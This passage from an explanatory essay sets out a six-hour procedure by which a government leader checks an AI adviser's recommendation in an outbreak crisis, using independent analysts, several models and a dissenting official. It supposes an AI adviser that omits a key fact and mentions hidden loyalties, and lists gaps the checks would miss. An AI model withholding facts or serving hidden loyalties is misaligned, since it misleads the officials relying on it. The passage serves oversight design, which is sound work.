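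Researchers have made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but that its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As with tests for hidden loyalties, a clean result would be only slight reassurance, and it can't replace reading the reports.

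### One decision, checked

Suppose the head of government receives the adviser's recommendation at 9 a.m. and must decide by 8 p.m. whether to accuse the rival. Reading one report takes about five minutes, so ten analysts could read all 400 in three hours and twenty minutes. The government could then follow this schedule.

| Time | What happens | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:20 | The leader writes down how likely she thinks each explanation is, and her options, before she reads the recommendation | Advice that changes her mind without adding facts |
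| 9:20–12:40 | Ten analysts who have seen no AI output read 40 reports each and list any that could change the decision; three models with different past errors each read all 400 and fill in one standard form | Omissions, and faults in a single model |
| 12:40–1:40 | Two senior analysts compare the lists, the forms and the adviser's briefing, and look up every discrepancy in the original reports | Invented or distorted facts |
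| 1:40–2:10 | A fourth model writes a 150-word objection to the leading option, with references, and two officials check them | Weak reasoning that everyone had accepted |
| 2:10–2:40 | An official who really disagrees makes the case to the leader | Options that nobody listed, and misjudgements of the rival |
| 2:40–3:00 | The leader rereads her morning note and decides | Momentum towards the first recommendation |

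This takes six hours and uses about 37 hours of staff time and 70 minutes of the leader's. She should set rules for using the results before any crisis. For example, she might make a public accusation only if the analysts and most of the models separately support it and no factual discrepancy remains. Otherwise she would take a step she can reverse, such as calling the rival's health minister to ask for samples. She would also limit how much an extreme estimate from any one model can influence her, as the trust region does. Meanwhile, the government can start screening travellers at nine o'clock, since that does little harm if the outbreak turns out to be flu.

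In this example, the adviser left out the burst pipe, but one of the ten analysts finds it. By 1:40 p.m. the senior analysts have the repair order, and by 3 p.m. the leader is on the phone with the health minister.

Most of the staff time is spent reading, which is probably worthwhile. If the models share half their errors, adding six more models would lower the rate of wrong majorities only from 5.8% to 5.0%. If the analysts caught four out of five of the models' mistakes, the rate would fall to about 1.2%.

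With only an hour, she could still write her note, consult the three models, check the references in one short objection and telephone the official who disagrees. She would not have time for the analysts' reading, which is the best protection against an omission that all the models share, so she would have good reason to take only reversible steps.

Even the full procedure would miss several things. If the rival planted the report about the pipe, the analysts and the models would all be relying on false information. Two reports may matter only when read together, but go to different analysts. The models and the analysts learned from the same history, so they may all assume that the rival's leader will behave as he did in the last crisis.

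The procedure would also miss any belief the leader had already picked up from the adviser, because it would be in the note she writes at nine o'clock. Comparing that note with ones she wrote before she had the adviser might show that her beliefs had changed, but not why.
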